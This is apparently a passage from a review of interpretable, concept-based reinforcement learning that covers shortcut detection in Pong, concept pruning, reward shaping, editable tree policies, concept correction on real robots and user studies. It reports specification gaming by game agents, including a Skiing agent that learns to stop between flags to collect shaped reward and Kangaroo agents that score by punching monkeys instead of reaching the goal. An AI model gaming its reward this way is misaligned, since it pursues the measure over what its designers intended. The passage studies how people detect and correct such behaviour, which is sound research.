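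None of this work needed a concept bottleneck, but the experimenters had put the coin at the end of every level themselves, so they knew to test whether the agent was relying on the end of the level. In Pong, by contrast, the correlation came from how the original programmers wrote the opponent. Researchers had tested pixel agents on the game since 2013, but Delfosse and colleagues say nobody had reported this problem before they read the tree.

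Routine behavioural tests could have found the shortcut in Pong. The game has only three moving objects, and hiding each one in turn would have shown that the agents couldn't play without seeing the opponent. This search is harder in more complicated games. With twenty objects, a tester might have to find a sensible way to separate each of 190 pairs. A readable policy can shorten the search by showing which relations the agent checks.

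Finding shortcuts this way doesn't necessarily require using an agent with a lower return. People could use a concept agent only to find suspicious relations, then test a stronger pixel agent for the same weaknesses. In Pong, this would have worked for DQN and PPO, which shared the SCoBots' shortcut, but it would have raised a false alarm for IMPALA. It could also miss any shortcut that depends on colours, background details or anything else the concept agent never receives.

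## Can people correct a policy through its concepts, and at what price?

In a few games, researchers have corrected a policy through its concepts with little or no loss of performance. Removing the opponent from the concept set stopped the Pong agent from relying on its shortcut, and its score in the original game did not fall. But in Boxing, pruning lowered the agent's score from 97 to 69. Nearly all the "experts" in these experiments were the researchers or computer programs, so there is much less evidence about how well other people could correct a policy.

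### Removing the opponent from Pong

Delfosse and colleagues describe four ways to prune a SCoBot before training. A person can remove:

- an object or one of its properties, such as the score display in Pong
- a relation, such as colour
- a relation between particular objects, such as the vertical distance between the two paddles
- actions that duplicate other actions

For Pong, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. This is safer than removing only the distance between the paddles, because a network that still received both paddles' heights could compute the distance by subtraction.

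The guided agents averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong and the unguided agents 17.2, well within the spread of almost two points. The guided agents could also play when the opponent was invisible, while the unguided agents did no better than random play. This second result follows almost automatically from the pruning, because the guided agent never received the opponent's position. The invisible opponent still plays normally, so the agent's input doesn't change.

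Delfosse and colleagues explain that the pruned agents can win without knowing where the opponent is because they hit steep shots, which this opponent struggles to catch. Knowing the opponent's position should help a player aim, so pruning it might lower the score against a better opponent.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the opponent, either. The guided agents also lost colours, speed, several other concepts and two of their six actions. The shorter concept list may have made learning easier and hidden a small loss in performance. The correction required training from scratch, which took just under six hours.

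### Rewarding the agent for its concept values

A person can also use the concepts to add a reward during training. Delfosse and colleagues write it as

R = Σ α·g

where g is the value of a concept, α is a weight that the person chooses for it, and the sum runs over all the concepts. A positive weight rewards high values and a negative weight penalises them. In the frame of Pong described earlier, the paddle was 24 pixels below the ball. A weight of −0.01 on that distance would subtract 0.24 from the reward at that step, which gives the agent a reason to stay level with the ball.

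This kind of reward helps new agents in Pong because they rarely win a point. To beat the opponent, an agent usually has to hit the ball within 3 pixels of either end of its paddle, and Delfosse and colleagues estimate that about 3 per cent of attempts succeed. An agent moving at random needed 2,230 steps on average to win a point. With an added reward for staying close to the ball, a new agent won one about every 820 steps. Agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent's paddle, so the reward may prevent this shortcut even without pruning.

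An added reward can go wrong, as it did in the game Skiing. The game subtracts points as time passes and withholds the large reward for passing through gates until the end, so an agent has difficulty learning which moves earned it. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance to the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between the flags.

Stopping can be the best policy. In an invented example, suppose a skier earns 10 points for each step spent between the flags and loses 5 points per step as a time penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying there forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500 points, so the agent has little reason to finish the course.

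The researchers then added a reward for speed. Their final formula also uses the change in distance between steps instead of the distance itself, so a skier who has stopped gets no extra reward. The guided agents scored −6,530, compared with −23,004 for the unguided agents and −4,336 for the human reference player.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had described a way to avoid such traps in 1999. They proved that an added reward leaves the best policies unchanged if it has the form

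γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s and s′ are the states before and after a step, and Φ is any score that the designer gives to states. Moving towards a flag then earns about as much as moving away from it loses, so an agent can't profit by lingering or going back and forth. A reward for the change in distance nearly fits this form, but a bonus for speed generally doesn't.

The theorem also limits what a safe reward can do. If the game's own reward favours the wrong goal, adding a reward of this form can only help the agent find the best policy for that goal. A designer who wants to correct the goal has to give up the guarantee.

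### Why return is the wrong measure in Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, an agent can earn more points by punching monkeys than by climbing up to rescue the baby kangaroo. To change this, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for making progress towards the baby. The agent earns one point per pixel for moving right on two of the four floors and left on the other two, and a fifth of a point for each pixel it climbs. The guided agents completed the level in every test, but the unguided SCoBots and the pixel agents trained alongside them did not complete it.

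This reward nearly specifies the route. A weighted sum is not enough to define it, because the right direction depends on which floor the player is on, so the researchers wrote a short program that first works out where the player is.

The guided agents averaged 4,050 points and the unguided ones 2,777, so in this comparison the agents that pursued the intended goal also scored more. But a pixel agent trained in the older version of the game scored 13,297. Anyone judging by return alone would choose the pixel agent and conclude that the guided SCoBot had lost more than two-thirds of the available score.

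That conclusion could be badly wrong. Another pixel agent with almost the same score got zero when researchers removed the monkeys and coconuts, which suggests it had never learned to climb to the joey. So part of the gap may be points that an agent loses by doing what the designers wanted.

The guided agent may also just be less skilful. People scored highly in the version without monkeys or coconuts, so a good player doesn't need to fight. To measure how much the correction reduces performance, researchers would need to report both the return and how often each agent reaches the joey, with all agents playing the same version.

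### How guidance changed the scores

The table shows how much the guided SCoBots gained or lost compared with the unguided ones in each game, in game points and in human-normalised points.

| Game | Change in score | Change on the human scale | Guidance included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | +16,474 | +129 | Rewards for approaching the gates and for speed |
| Kangaroo | +1,273 | +43 | Reward for climbing; 10 of 18 actions removed |
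| Bowling | +31 | +22 | Only the four nearest objects kept |
| Seaquest | +1,356 | +7 | All relations between objects removed |
| Pong | +0.3 | +1 | Opponent removed |
| Freeway | +0.1 | 0 | Only the four nearest objects kept |
| Asterix | −37 | 0 | Colour and several relations removed |
| Tennis | −2.4 | −15 | Velocity removed; 4 of 18 actions removed |
| Boxing | −28 | −669 | Earlier positions, speed and velocity removed |

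The gain in Seaquest and the loss in Boxing are large compared with the spread, but the gain in Kangaroo is slightly smaller than the spread of the unguided agents.

Removing concepts cannot improve the best possible policy, so the gain in Seaquest must come from easier learning. The game has many objects, and their coordinates alone can make up 172 inputs, before any relations are computed. With fewer concepts, the agent has fewer irrelevant inputs to learn to ignore.

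The Boxing agent, by contrast, apparently needed the information about movement that pruning removed. Pruning also lowered the Boxing score in the later experiments by Grandien and colleagues. Both teams included people who knew these games well, so choosing what to remove is evidently hard even with that knowledge.

One safeguard is to check the return after each change. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, do this for edits to a finished tree. Their program proposes a simplification, runs the edited policy, and records its return and measures of readability. Checking each concept this way would take longer, because an agent usually has to be retrained after losing an input.

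### Editing the rules by hand

A person may be able to correct a readable policy without retraining it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* presents INTERPRETER, a method that copies a neural network into a short Python program. The program chooses actions by testing object coordinates and the differences between them.

One Pong program used the opponent's height in one of its six tests. The researchers replaced it with the ball's height and changed nothing else. The edited program played ordinary Pong as well as before, and its score no longer dropped in LazyEnemy, a variant where the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball.

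The edit was simple partly because the two heights are nearly equal in normal play, so the old threshold still worked. If a shortcut relied on an object's colour, for example, the person would have to work out what to test instead.

INTERPRETER's developers also edited a program for Seaquest, where agents earn points by shooting enemies and tend not to bring the divers they collect to the surface. They added two lines at the start that make the agent go up whenever a diver's horizontal coordinate is above zero. The share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent.

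Adding the new rule is a much more direct correction than pruning the SCoBot for Seaquest, which doubled the score without any evidence that the agent saved more divers. But the rule comes before all the others, so it can also override a decision to shoot or to avoid a shark. The rescue rate alone doesn't show how the edit affected the return.

### Correcting concepts while the agent plays

Test-time intervention corrects the concept values a policy receives without changing the policy itself. To test this with LICORICE agents, Ye and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each concept in CartPole, and gave each concept in DoorKey, DynamicObstacles and Boxing a 20 per cent chance of changing at random. They then restored the true values of one concept after another, starting with the concept whose correction helped most by itself.

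The errors lowered the return considerably, and it recovered as more concepts were corrected. In a DoorKey example, changing only whether the door was open changed the agent's next action.

Correcting a few concepts may not be enough. DoorKey has 12 concepts, so by a rough calculation, if the errors are independent, at least one concept is wrong in about 93 per cent of steps. After somebody corrects six, at least one of the other six is still wrong in about 74 per cent of steps. It is therefore important to choose concepts that matter to the decision, but Ye and colleagues found the best order by testing each correction first, which a person watching a live agent couldn't do.

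The test is also easier than repairing real mistakes. The action part of the policy, f, was trained without the artificial errors, so removing them restored the kind of input it was trained on. If f has instead learned to compensate for a real predictor's consistent mistakes, correcting them could make the agent play worse.

Raman and colleagues corrected a random half of the concepts in policies whose concepts they had selected automatically. Except in CartPole, they shortened the training of the predictors and policies so that there would be more errors to correct. After the corrections, policies with concepts chosen by their algorithm, DRS, scored 40 per cent higher than the best alternative in CartPole, 87 per cent in MiniGrid, 4 per cent in Pong and 0.5 per cent in Boxing.

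These percentages compare DRS with other ways of choosing concepts, not corrected policies with uncorrected ones. In CartPole, correcting half the concepts improved the DRS policy by only 7 per cent, and correcting three-quarters improved it by 30 per cent.

Raman and colleagues argue that policies with well-chosen concepts benefit more from the same amount of human effort. Their CartPole results don't clearly support this. DRS led the alternatives by at least 58 per cent before any correction and by 40 per cent after half the concepts were corrected, which suggests that correction helped the alternatives more. They also offer a proof that the better set of concepts stays ahead after correction, but it relies heavily on the assumptions that a lower abstraction error means a higher return and that the ranking of two sets doesn't change with their accuracy.

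### From simulated robots to real ones

When Zabounidis and colleagues moved their strict concept policy for the game of tag from simulation to real robots, its win rate fell from 83 to 25 per cent. With every concept corrected at every step, it won 19 out of 20 games, or 95 per cent.

The real robots moved and turned differently from the simulated ones, which made the predictions much less accurate. In simulation, the typical error in the angle to an opponent was about 18 degrees, based on the reported mean squared error. On the real robots it was about 107 degrees. The agent often acted as though an opponent in front of it were off to the side or behind.

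Correcting only some of the concepts gave mixed results:

| Concepts corrected | Wins in simulation (%) | Wins on real robots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 25 |
| Range, strategy, target | 84 | 20 |
| Orientation, position | 78 | 80 |
| All except strategy | 81 | 60 |
| All five | 84 | 95 |

Correcting the angles and distances provided most of the benefit on the real robots. Correcting the range and target as well lowered the win rate from 80 to 60 per cent. With 20 games per setting, that drop could be due to chance, but Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that these corrections made the agent's predictions of the attackers' strategy less accurate. Correct values for some concepts can lead the agent into situations where it gets others wrong.

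The concepts needed little correction in simulation. Correcting all of them raised the strict policy's win rate from 74 to 80 per cent with three robots per team and from 78 to 86 per cent with five, but neither gain was statistically significant. On the real robots, corrections didn't help the policy with a residual, probably because the unnamed numbers in its residual were also wrong and nobody could correct those. It won two games out of 20 without corrections and none with them.

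The concepts influenced behaviour in sensible ways. Forcing the strategy concept to "left" made the simulated defenders move left. Forcing "in range" to be true made them try to tag much more often, and giving both defenders the same target lowered their win rate. A person could therefore use such concepts to direct a robot as well as correct it.

But a program made the corrections, not a person. It calculated the true values from robot positions, which a motion-capture system recorded in the real games. If such a program is available whenever the robots play, it could replace the learned predictor. People are also far too slow to make these corrections in many tasks. For example, a full CartPole episode has 500 steps in 10 seconds of simulated time, with four concepts to check at each step.

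### Which corrections need a bottleneck?

Concept-based rewards don't require a concept bottleneck, because a program can calculate them from the game's memory during training while the policy receives only pixels. For example, the pixel agent that outscored the guided SCoBot in Skiing also trained with extra rewards.

Delfosse and colleagues did not give their own pixel agents such rewards. Giving a pixel agent the same reward for climbing in Kangaroo would show whether the bottleneck helped at all in reaching the joey.

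When a policy uses a list of objects, deleting one entry is enough to remove a shortcut. Removing one without a bottleneck is also possible, but it can take more work. Training pixel agents in LazyEnemy from the start worked, but someone first had to reprogram the game. Another option would be to paint over the opponent in every image.

Removing a concept from the bottleneck also gives a stronger guarantee than training a pixel agent on altered games. The pixel agent may still use the opponent's position in some situations, but a policy that never receives that position can't use it unless another concept reveals it. That exception hardly matters in Pong, but in a game with twenty moving objects, a person might remove one misleading object and leave another that moves with it.

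Test-time intervention requires named concepts that the policy acts on, and editing rules by hand requires both such concepts and a readable policy. These two kinds of correction could justify accepting a lower return, but they are also the ones for which evidence from real users matters most.

### What happens when other people try?

In INTERPRETER's own user study, 19 machine learning practitioners rated four Pong policies, including one from SCoBots and one from INSIGHT. They scored each policy from 0 to 10 on how well they could see which inputs mattered, follow the decisions, trust the policy and correct it. INTERPRETER came first, ahead of NUDGE's logical rules.

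The survey is weak evidence that anyone could successfully correct a policy. Participants only rated the policies and didn't have to edit them, and they were told they didn't need to read the policies carefully. The SCoBots example was a long list of rules with confidence values, not the decision tree of the published version.

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a more demanding test of whether people can follow a policy. Researchers timed fifteen participants as they worked out which action a decision tree, a list of rules and a simple neural network for CartPole would each choose in five states. This measures understanding directly, but a person can trace a decision correctly without knowing how to improve it.

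User studies of interpretable policies are rare, partly because they are expensive and partly because researchers don't agree on what "interpretable" means, according to *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025). The paper proposes automatic measures of how easily a person could work through a policy, and these led to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. No type of policy offered the best balance of readability and return in every task.

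People's corrections can also make a model worse. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts and lay people corrected concept bottleneck models outside reinforcement learning, changing two or three concepts on average. The experts' changes lowered accuracy. Lay people's changes lowered it when the model was already accurate but helped when the model was inaccurate. The participants' understanding of the concepts often seemed not to match how the models used them. Simulated corrections with perfect values can't reveal this problem.

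The closest test of people correcting a readable agent is *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024). Its 50 participants played Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an AI agent prepare and deliver soup together. Some participants could see the AI agent's decision tree and change it between games. The tree used named facts, such as what each player was holding and whether a pot was ready, to choose whole tasks such as "get an onion". The game supplied these facts, so the agent didn't have to learn them from images.

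Existing agents had much room to improve. In a kitchen designed to reward cooperation, two simple programs that shared ingredients scored 408, while two that worked separately scored 306. People playing with agents trained by a recent method did little better than the programs that worked separately.

Teams whose human member could edit the tree scored higher than teams with a tree they couldn't change, but lower than teams with an opaque neural network. Editing therefore recovered only part of the return lost by using a readable tree. Paleja and colleagues also found the networks easier to train. Every kind of team scored below the simple program that shared ingredients.
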